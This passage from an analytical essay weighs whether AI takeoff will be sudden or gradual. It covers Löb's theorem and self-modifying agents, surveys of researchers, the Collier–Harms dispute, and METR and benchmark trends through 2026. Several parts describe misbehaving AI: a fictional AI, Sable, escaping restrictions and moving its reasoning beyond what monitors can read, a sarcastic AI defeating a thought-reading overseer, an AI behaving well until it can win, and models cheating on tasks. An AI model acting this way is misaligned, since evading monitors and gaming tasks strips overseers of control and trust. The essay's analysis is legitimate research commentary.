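2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. The successor will be cleverer and will face situations the parent can't foresee, so the parent can't check its actions one by one. The parent knows only that the successor will take an action b if T proves that b is safe.
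4. To conclude that b really is safe, the parent has to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
5. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if T already proves that b is safe. The parent would have to prove the safety of every action in advance, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

The parent therefore can't approve a successor that is exactly as careful as itself. It could approve one with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can show that a weaker one is reliable. But each generation would then need a weaker system than the last, and an agent that started ten levels up would run out of weaker systems after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by logic, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

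The Löbian obstacle is easy to confuse with the fact that a Gödel machine can't use a good rewrite unless it can prove the rewrite is good. The LessWrong comment *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* corrects someone who confused the two. Losing a few unprovable rewrites might not matter much, but the Löbian obstacle rules out even a successor that will prove that everything it does is good.

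If the obstacle affects the speed of takeoff, it slows it. An agent that insists on proof before rewriting itself, and can't get one, has to stay as it is, while a less careful agent can rewrite itself whenever its tests look good. But the obstacle may not slow real systems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time.

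Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting an AI's goals, the goals have a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten rewrites but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. This matters most for an AI that will rewrite itself very often. Yudkowsky assumed such an AI from the start, so the paper can't be evidence that one will exist, or that a thousand rewrites will take a day rather than a century.

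He wrote that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. He argued that someone who can't describe such a player is too confused about chess to build a program like Deep Blue. This is a reasonable defence of starting with the ideal case, but nobody could have used the perfect player to predict when Deep Blue would win. MIRI's later agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has a heading for "Vingean reflection", the study of how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself, which is also a question about trust rather than speed.

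### Wanting to improve and being able to

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all AIs will seek to better understand and improve themselves, because this helps them reach whatever goals they have. This is the best-known argument that an AI will want to improve itself.

This motive barely depends on the size of the improvements. Suppose an agent will work for 1,000 days and must give up one day's output to rewrite itself. It recovers that loss if the rewrite makes each remaining day just over 0.1 per cent more productive, so it would want the rewrite whether the gain was 0.2 per cent or a thousandfold. To forecast a takeoff, we need to know which of these gains the agent will find, and the argument about motives holds equally well for either.

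Omohundro also gave a reason why a system might delay changing itself. A bad change could stop it working, or garble its description of its own goals so that it later pursued the wrong ones. Since either would be a catastrophe by the system's current goals, he expected it to put a lot of effort into understanding a change before making it.

Omohundro's argument does remove one possible obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because it gives a reason to expect that AIs will be inclined to improve themselves. Hutter thought disinclination was the obstacle on Chalmers's list most likely to prevent an explosion, though still not very likely to. But AIs could still run short of chips or good ideas, and an AI doesn't need the motive if its developers are already working to improve it. A self-improvement drive makes it more likely that an AI will improve itself against its developers' wishes, which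 is a good reason to worry about control even if takeoff is slow.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) shows how an argument about an AGI's goals can become one about speed. It starts with self-improvement as a goal of almost any AGI, and notes that an upgraded AGI would be better at finding further upgrades. It then predicts a possible explosion "if the pace of this process increases". The prediction about speed depends entirely on that condition, and the review lists reasons why it might fail, including diminishing returns and physical limits on intelligence.

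### What a jump would also require

Someone who accepts all these results needs several further premises to reach a sudden, local takeoff:

| Further premise | Needed for | Why the theory doesn't supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The first very capable AI is close to an ideal agent | A takeoff through self-rewriting | The theorems assume such an agent |
| It understands its own design well enough to improve it | A takeoff through self-rewriting | A Gödel machine has its own code among its axioms from the start |
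| Far better programs can run on hardware it can get | A fast takeoff | AIXI is the best agent with unlimited computing power, and its definition gives no limit for a particular computer |
| The AI can find and check those programs quickly | A fast takeoff | Schmidhuber's bound on search time can run to millions of years |
| Gains stay large through many rounds of improvement | A fast takeoff that goes far | No theorem here gives the returns to self-improvement |
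| Systems just short of the leap are of little use | A jump | The intelligence score allows any number of levels below AIXI |
| Rivals can't copy the leader or keep up | A local takeoff | The Gödel machine and the tiling agents have no rivals |

All of these premises could be true. Yudkowsky defended several of them using the speed of transistors, the evolution of the brain and the gap between chimpanzees and humans. This is evidence about computers and animals, and people can assess it without knowing about AIXI or Löb's theorem. The premise about systems just short of the leap matters most for a jump. Without it, the others could still lead to an extremely fast takeoff, but people would have useful AI at every stage.

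### How a theory can steer expectations

People who blame the agent picture can accept all of this, because a theory can shape what its users expect without implying it. The tiling papers describe an agent, its goal, its proof system and its successor. They leave out developers, customers, training runs and the weaker AI systems already in use. Researchers using this model can ask whether the successor will keep the agent's goal, but not how useful the previous few versions were. Christiano's case for continuity depends on those earlier versions, and someone who rarely has reason to think about them could easily come to expect a jump.

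A critic of the tiling paper asked why MIRI had chosen this model of self-improving AI. The critic suggested that it could equally have used the Chinese economy, or a chess program that keeps statistics on which ways of evaluating a position win more games and adjusts itself to use them. The critic argued that perhaps ten billion models were about as plausible as MIRI's, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant.

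The critic was asking whether the research would make AI safer, but the examples also show how the choice of model could affect a forecast. Someone who started from the economy would probably imagine decades of growth spread over millions of firms, while someone thinking of the chess program might expect gains to shrink as its evaluations approached the best available. A jump is much easier to imagine for a program that can replace all its code overnight.

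Yudkowsky replied that he would also be interested in a paper about an economy that builds another economy while preserving its basic prices. He said that researchers have to start somewhere, and that a first formal model is useful partly because people can state exactly what it fails to do. This answers the complaint that MIRI's choice was arbitrary, but a convenient starting point can still influence what researchers expect from real AI.

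Hutter's example counts against a strong version of this charge. AIXI shaped his view of where AI was heading, since he thought competition might produce agents increasingly close to it until they formed a society of AIXIs. But he based his expectations about speed on hardware, and he expected many agents rather than one. In *From AGI to ASI*, the theory even encourages a gradual picture, because Genewein and colleagues use the intelligence score to treat human-level AI and superintelligence as regions of one continuum.

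So the mathematics of ideal agents doesn't lead everyone who uses it to expect a jump. It is more plausible that Yudkowsky's older, informal picture of a single program that understands and rewrites itself led people to expect one.

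## Whether beliefs about takeoff tracked the use of agent models

Hutter and Yudkowsky both worked with ideal agents, but only Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff. If reasoning about ideal agents tends to make people expect one, that expectation should be more common among people who reason this way than among people who don't.

The table below compares ten participants in the debate. A "yes" in the second column means that the person reasoned from idealized agents, in prose or in mathematics, in the works named in the last column. A "no" means only that those works don't rely on such agents. Cells are blank where the works leave the question open. Hanson is clearly a "no". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, not from abstract descriptions of systems. Ngo is harder to place. In the AXRP podcast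 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he gives several meanings of general intelligence. One of them, the ability to act coherently over weeks or months, is close to what agent theorists idealize.

| Person | Reasoned from idealized agents? | Expected a jump? | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | | Essay of 1965 |
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Debate with Hanson, 2008; tiling paper, 2013 |
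| Hanson | No | No, though he thought it possible | Debate with Yudkowsky, 2008; interview with AI Impacts |
| Hutter | Yes | No, he expected an acceleration | Hutter, 2012 |
| Legg | Yes | No, more likely a series of large changes | *From AGI to ASI*, 2026, with others |
| Christiano | No | Probably not | *Takeoff speeds*, 2018; debate with Yudkowsky, 2021 |
| Drexler | No | | *Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019 |
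| Demski | Yes | | Exchange with Ngo, 2018 |
| Ngo | Mostly as a critic | Once found a case for it fairly compelling, later less so | Essay of 2018; conversation with Yudkowsky, 2021 |
| Byrnes | Partly | Yes | *Foom & Doom 1*, 2025 |

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano fit the pattern. Hutter and Legg don't, although they built a measure of intelligence around an ideal agent. Hutter imagined a virtual world that starts out much like ours, perhaps inhabited by scanned human minds, and then speeds up. He thought people outside could record events there and study them in slow motion for a while, though they would fall further and further behind. Vinge, who isn't in the table, would be an exception in the other direction, since he expected a very abrupt change without relying on an ideal agent.

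We could classify Byrnes as reasoning from ideal agents or not, because the simple core of intelligence he expects resembles an ideal agent in some ways but not in others. Without Ngo, who changed his mind, and the three people with blank cells, six people remain. If Byrnes counts as reasoning from ideal agents, two of the four people who reason this way expect a jump, while the two who don't reason this way expect no jump. If he doesn't count, one of the three people in each group expects a jump, and the association disappears.

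Ngo's change of mind isn't evidence of a link either, since he attributed it to the role of human culture, not to anything about agents. Yudkowsky's case is less informative, because he kept both his picture of agents and his expectation of a sudden end.

Some of the most useful answers are missing. Demski's would matter most, because he worked on agent foundations at MIRI, but his exchange with Ngo was about what the theory is for, not about takeoff. If we had a few more answers from people in his position, we would know much more about whether Yudkowsky or Hutter is the exception.

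### Shared reading and self-selection

These ten people didn't form their views independently, so even a strong pattern among them would not show what caused it. Hutter and Legg, the two clearest exceptions, devised their intelligence score together and both co-wrote the 2026 paper, so they amount to little more than one independent case. Yudkowsky developed much of his case while arguing with Hanson, and Ngo and Christiano later debated Yudkowsky at length.

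In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) guesses that most people in AI safety chose the field because of Yudkowsky in one way or another. Anyone who learned about AI from his early writing read about ideal agents and a sudden takeoff in the same essays. They could have accepted both ideas without inferring either from the other.

People may also give weight to a belief before they know the reasons for it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, told AI Impacts that MIRI apparently still believed in a fast takeoff. He didn't clearly understand its reasons but expected that they would make him think a fast takeoff more likely. Christiano said in the same series of interviews that very few people in machine learning agreed with MIRI's intuitions or even knew where they came from. He said most of those who tried to follow the dispute understood one side or the other but couldn't connect the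 two.

Some alignment researchers themselves described their field as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders, in written comments reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The survey covered about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom responded to recruitment posts on LessWrong and a forum for effective altruists.

A similar problem arises with AI experts in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) divides them into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The experts least worried about AI also knew least about such ideas. Learning about agents may make people worry,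 but people who are already worried probably also read more about the subject, and a single survey can't separate these two effects.

### What surveys have measured

No published survey seems to have asked alignment researchers both what kind of takeoff they expect and whether they work on the theory of agents. AE Studio's survey had a large enough sample to compare the two, but its main results are about when AGI will arrive, which research looks promising, and the researchers' personalities and values. Its respondents were least enthusiastic about theoretical work, which includes much of what MIRI did.

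The closest thing to a test comes from eight members of the DeepMind alignment team, who gave their opinions on Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AGI to end in ruin. They mostly agreed that an AI that chooses actions for their results will not naturally let people correct it, which is a claim about agents. They were divided on whether fast gains in ability are likely and would break many safety measures at once. One member who mostly agreed with the claim about fast gains added that such gains need not be discontinuous. The team also listed the smoothness of progress and the pull towards goal-directed reasoning as separate points of dispute.

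As a group, these researchers accepted a central claim about ideal agents without agreeing on takeoff. We can't tell whether the same individuals accepted both claims, because the team sorted the answers to each item separately, from agreement to disagreement. The sample was also tiny, with only eight colleagues at one company.

All five people in the AI Impacts interviews, including Christiano and Hanson, seemed to expect no discontinuity. But the interviewers chose them for their relative optimism about AI safety, and people are often optimistic because they expect AI to develop gradually. So their agreement is weak evidence of how common their view is.

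Their reasons are more informative, since most had nothing to do with agents. Adam Gleave, another alignment researcher, thought a jump would require either a sudden insight or a large stock of unused computing power. He saw AI advancing through many small tricks and a lot of computing power, and companies were already spending billions on chips. Hanson took citation patterns as evidence that progress comes mainly from many modest contributions, since the few most-cited papers in every academic field receive a fairly small share of all citations.

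Brian Tomasik, a writer who spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, published a plot on his website Reducing Suffering of 23 people's takeoff views against their years of work on commercial software. People with more experience tended to expect a softer takeoff, by which he meant a gradual one that leaves time for society to adapt and for rivals to compete. He wanted to compare people who build working systems with people who analyse AI mathematically or philosophically, but he used years of commercial work because they were easier to count.

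Tomasik also described two camps. People at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought a hard takeoff relatively likely and were most impressed by the power of elegant mathematics. People at Humanity+ and other transhumanist organizations leaned towards a soft takeoff and were most impressed by messy, complex systems. We would expect this association if a taste for clean theory led people to predict a hard takeoff.

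But the first camp was also younger, and Tomasik warned that his sample was not at all random, since he mostly chose people whose views he already knew. He put the chart together in a few hours. The pattern also has exceptions. Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden leap very unlikely, while Bill Gates, after decades at Microsoft, largely agreed with Bostrom that AGI would become extremely powerful very quickly. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy questioned what experience proves, saying that the Uber drivers he asks about self-driving cars either aren't worried or don't know what he is talking about.

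For comparison, Reducing Suffering reports a broader survey of AI experts. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty years. These estimates are evidence of how fast the experts expected progress to be, but not of whether they expected it to come in jumps.

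### Whether the case for danger still needs a jump

By 2025, according to Collier, most people in AI safety were much less convinced than MIRI that a single AI would suddenly gain the power to defeat all of humanity. That year, Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They gave fast takeoff just two sentences in the introduction, but Collier argued in her review of the book that their case depends on it.

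Her argument starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence, and so can't learn from its mistakes as engineers normally do. She thinks this assumes that today's AI is too different from superintelligence to teach us anything about it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she thinks we will have more than one shot. She also accuses them of using evidence selectively. The best reason to expect extremely capable AI is that fairly capable AI exists and keeps improving, but in her view they use this trend to argue that AI is dangerous while ignoring how predictable the trend is.

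Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of the review that he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier reported this in the published review and disagreed. She found it very hard to believe that doom is certain, or that every attempt to prevent it must fail, without some radical discontinuity.

Max Harms, a novelist and researcher at MIRI, defended the book at greater length in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that MIRI had talked about a rapid intelligence explosion since its earliest days, but denied that the book's main argument needs one. The book claims that AI can surpass people, that developers don't know how to give it the right values, and that nearly any AI will want power. In his view, the speed of takeoff doesn't affect whether these claims are true. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable takes over without improving itself much.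 Harms said Yudkowsky and Soares had written it that way to show that their argument doesn't require a vast superintelligence.

He also thought Collier had conflated several ideas. Several AIs could take off at about the same time, so an intelligence explosion need not leave a single AI in charge. Continuous progress need not be slow either, since *AI 2027* extended existing trends and arrived at an intelligence explosion.

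To explain how we could have only one shot even without a discontinuity, Harms imagined astronomers discovering too late for a second attempt that an asteroid was on course for Earth. People already have spacecraft and know much that would help. They get only one attempt because failure would kill everyone, not because the asteroid is unlike anything they have studied. Harms accepted that slow progress would help, and that researchers should learn what they can from weaker AI. But he compared learning from weaker AI to practising on easier targets, and said that stopping a weak AI's takeover attempt would not give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

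In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate, but she stood by the narrower claim that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from the systems before it. She also objected that Harms had defined the dangerous AI as one that can take over the world, which doesn't show that every misaligned superintelligence could. She argued that an AI might outperform human experts at a huge range of tasks and still be unable to take over, perhaps because designing a biological weapon takes slow laboratory experiments as well as intelligence. What happened while such an AI existed but couldn't take over would depend on how people, and other AIs working with them, responded.

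Much of the discussion that followed was about whether Sable is a discontinuity. In the book, engineers set Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to change itself and escape its restrictions. Collier saw this as a new ability appearing suddenly. One commenter replied that earlier versions of Sable had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that the engineers, not the AI, had built its unreadable way of reasoning. The commenter also compared Sable's technical advances to those that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. Collier accepted the point about the engineers but noted that Sable's thoughts later change again, into a form the company's monitoring tools can't follow.

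Another commenter showed how that could happen without the AI becoming much more capable. Suppose a humourless overseer reads an earnest AI's thoughts as a safeguard. If the AI develops a sense of humour and starts using sarcasm, the overseer may still read the words correctly but miss what they mean, and the safeguard would stop working.

Harms and Collier disagree mainly about whether what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to the first AI that could kill everyone, rather than about how sudden the Sable scenario is. Suppose ten things can go wrong with that AI. In one world, all ten appear in weaker systems, and developers fix them. In another, developers find and fix eight, but the last two appear only once the AI is strong enough to take over, and each independently has an even chance of being fatal. AI's abilities could rise along the same smooth curve in both worlds,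 but people in the second would have only a one-in-four chance of surviving.

Harms is therefore right that "one shot" doesn't imply a jump in ability. But we can't tell from the smooth curve how many problems will remain hidden, and to be certain of doom, we would have to know that at least one fatal problem will. Harms conceded in a later comment that the book doesn't prove doom is certain, though he still thought it made a good case that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Collier had already said she thought gradual progress might keep people safe, but wasn't certain to.

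The eight researchers on the DeepMind alignment team were divided in a similar way. They broadly accepted that some problems may first appear in dangerous situations. One expected many alignment problems to show up early and many others to come later, as differences of degree became differences in kind. Another expected researchers to see demonstrations of the problems in advance. A third noted that if "dangerous" means that failure causes extinction, the first attempt has to succeed by definition.

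Past failures could help settle the matter, but people in the discussion interpreted them differently. One commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* argued that AIs have repeatedly got around safeguards even though very capable people have worked on the problem for years, so we should expect the same with stronger AI. Collier thought developers had fixed most of the notorious cases, or could have if they had made it a priority. Another commenter cited AI systems that cheated on their tasks, including OpenAI's o3. The companies knew about the cheating before release but couldn't fix it in time. That is evidence that some fixes are harder than Collier suggested, but the problem also showed up in a weaker system, before it could do great harm.

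One reason to think the lessons won't carry over comes from the idealized agent. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI with a lasting goal may behave well only until it can win. Harms raised a similar possibility, that the first truly dangerous AI might also be the first to put a lot of effort into scheming, but he said his argument didn't depend on it. The sarcastic AI doesn't need a goal of its own.

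## What AI progress since 2020 shows

Most of the forecasts in this dispute are older than today's AI systems, so we can check some of them against what has happened since. Others are about AI that can improve itself without human researchers, which nobody has built yet.

### How the forecasts of 2008 turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, scores predictions that Hanson and Yudkowsky made between 2008 and 2013. On each question, the reviewer asked whose view would have made later events more surprising.

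| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, according to the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or software copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems be able to share what they have learned? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
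| Do better algorithms matter far more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Very little | A great deal | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear, probably Hanson |

Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter millions of facts, such as that Bob works as an engineer. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would know almost nothing about the real world. Language models have since far outdone Cyc without needing any of its facts. The reviewer gave Yudkowsky less credit for expecting AI before brain copies, because he and Robin Hanson had both been very unsure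 about dates.

Yudkowsky had doubts about sharing partly because AI designs were varied in 2008. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out varied and then converge. AI did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on the transformer. Engineers now routinely build one network on top of what another has learned. They can even fine-tune two copies of an image generator differently, average the numbers inside them, and get a sensible blend.

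Some readers of the review thought Yudkowsky had won this point, because averaging works only between networks with a common origin and developers mostly train each new language model from scratch. That objection is fair for learned content, but it doesn't apply to methods. An improvement to the transformer helps with speech, images and text, whoever discovers it.

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power, having guessed that a desktop computer would be enough. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, a much larger network than its developers could have trained without graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold in eight years.

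The best objection is that algorithms have also mattered a great deal. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms and more computing power have contributed about equally to the gains of recent years. One reader of the review thought that researchers in 2008 would have got a long way on the hardware of the time if they had been sent the papers that explain modern language models. Yudkowsky told Ngo that developers use so much computing power because of their own cognitive limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He may be right that a far more efficient design exists, but he was forecasting what people would build, and the designs they found first needed a lot of computing power.

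The last two questions are harder to score. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but language models learn from a large share of all human writing. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, or even one or two important ones, separated the AI of 2008 from superhuman AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. But the transformer is a simple idea. Some readers thought Hanson would have expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill. Yudkowsky has since said that he argued against this in the debate and that GPT-3 proved him right. The reviewer searched the debate and found no clear prediction to that effect.

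Overall, the reviewer thought Hanson had probably done a little better. The reviewer also credited Hanson's method, because he had based his successful forecasts only on ordinary economics, while Yudkowsky had based his failed ones about computing power on his reading of human evolution. Another reader was more critical of both men, suggesting that a prediction may never have been a real forecast if people still can't agree how it turned out.

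Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc and brain copies, but those views had little to do with ideal agents. He was wrong, or at best half right, in thinking that an AI's gains would stay inside it and that a well-designed mind would need little hardware. Those parts of his 2008 case relied most on the picture of a single, self-contained, efficient mind, and they were his main reasons for expecting a local and sudden takeoff.

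### The Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky's one near-term forecast was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model had worked under the same rules as the students. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google also reached gold that month, and Christiano confirmed that the forecast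 had come true.

Yudkowsky had thought AI was unlikely to win gold, but he had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. Under the usual rule for updating on evidence, someone who had trusted both men's forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. If AI had failed, they should have favoured Christiano's by only 92 to 84. Christiano later thought it unreasonable to apply the rule so mechanically, because neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

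The result was not much of a jump. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out shortly before the contest that Google's specialized system AlphaProof had already solved four of the six problems in 2024, which is silver-medal standard. The best general-purpose language models could solve two of the six problems in a similar American contest. Gold was a big step up for general-purpose models, but AI had been close to gold for a year. Christiano had said in advance that silver wouldn't surprise him.

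He had also said that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent, because gold would suggest that progress depends on how much effort engineers make rather than on gradual scaling. But he thought it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people invest, since few had been investing in theorem-proving. By his own standard, the result is significant evidence for a fast takeoff but weak evidence for a jump in progress.

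### Surprise and discontinuity

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September.

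These errors are about speed. Forecasters can be badly wrong about a smooth curve if they expected a gentler slope. They can also foresee a jump. The physicists who calculated the power of the first atomic bomb were not very surprised by it, though it was thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives. So Todd's findings count against people who expected a slow takeoff in calendar time, but they don't show whether AI progress jumped ahead of its trend.

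METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's earlier forecast that this length would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after its previous model, and METR's estimate for it was already about 12 hours.

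The forecaster's figures imply that the best AI could manage tasks of about 5 hours at the end of 2025. Going from 5 to 12 hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, which would have taken about eight months at the average rate since 2019, or between five and six months at the faster rate since 2023. So the new model was three to six months ahead of the trend. This was enough to make a careful forecast wrong, but AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress.

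That threshold is hard to apply to anything growing so fast. At the rate since 2023, ten years of progress would multiply the task length about 250 million times. An AI that made that jump from 12 hours could do tasks that take a person more than a million working years. A jump of one year's progress would multiply the task length by seven, which would already leave a large gap in the abilities of the systems people had. For AI, asking whether people had systems of intermediate ability is more useful than asking how many years ahead a model was.

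### Why a test score can leap

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules an AI has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. A score between 0 and 100 per cent can rise sharply even while the ability behind it improves steadily, so this result doesn't by itself show a sudden gain in ability.

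Suppose each puzzle has a difficulty, and the odds of solving it multiply by the same amount every month. If a model's score starts at 1 per cent and has to reach 70.3 per cent eight months later, the odds must roughly double each month:

| Months | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 4% | 13% | 38% | 70% | 90% | 97% |

The score rises by 3 points in the first two months and by 33 in the last two before November, although ability improves equally in both periods. Someone who looked at the test in March and again in November would see a leap. The two scores therefore aren't enough to show whether the real models improved this steadily. Scores also depend on how the test is run. Astra scored 100 per cent, nearly 30 points higher, when the test ran in a way that suited OpenAI's models.

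Researchers argued about the same problem in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models scored close to chance and models above a certain size suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the way models were scored often produced the leap. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets no marks unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 98 per cent it scores 82 per cent. Marking each digit separately would show smooth improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues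 switched to measures that gave partial credit, many of the sudden gains disappeared.

Both sides had a point that matters for takeoff. Because the underlying progress is smooth, developers can often see an ability coming if they measure the right thing. But usefulness may still appear suddenly, since a bank has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same dispute about perplexity in 2021, and better statistics don't fully resolve it.

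Tests with a maximum score can also hide a jump in ability. Once AI scores 94 per cent on FrontierMath, a model ten times better can gain only 6 more points. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often get this close to the maximum within two years of the benchmark's release. Smooth progress on old tests is therefore weak evidence that future progress will be smooth.

### How long a task AI can do

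METR's measure avoids part of this problem because task length has no upper limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve showing how each AI's success rate changes with the time people needed. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 50 per cent of the time. The AI usually needs much less time than a person to do the same task.

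For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that the doubling time was by then about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

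At these rates, the horizon would multiply by about 3.6, 7 and 10 each year. Growth seems to have sped up, though METR also changed its tasks during this period. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in 2025, Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in early 2026, and Astra about 40 hours later that year, so the horizon did not jump from minutes to years. People could use all of these models and study how they failed, as Christiano had expected.

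But the scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of these tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks became steadily harder. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with only a small gain in ability, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, would take a much larger gain. A leap in this part of METR's chart would not necessarily mean a leap in ability, just as Hutter found with his two ways of scoring chess.

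METR also measures these horizons on self-contained tasks, most of which have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the METR trend between June and October 2026.

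METR's November update also included less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found similar weaknesses when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better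 work by people.

Neither side expected this unevenness. Yudkowsky had expected an AI that could do research to have a full range of mental abilities. Current models can do a week of programming but can't reliably tell which of their results matter. An AI could stay this uneven for years, or one more advance in judgment could suddenly make all its other skills much more useful. We can't tell which is more likely from trends in programming tasks.

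### A bend or a step

Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has not released. In 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, with this index as their main public evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the year and a half before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

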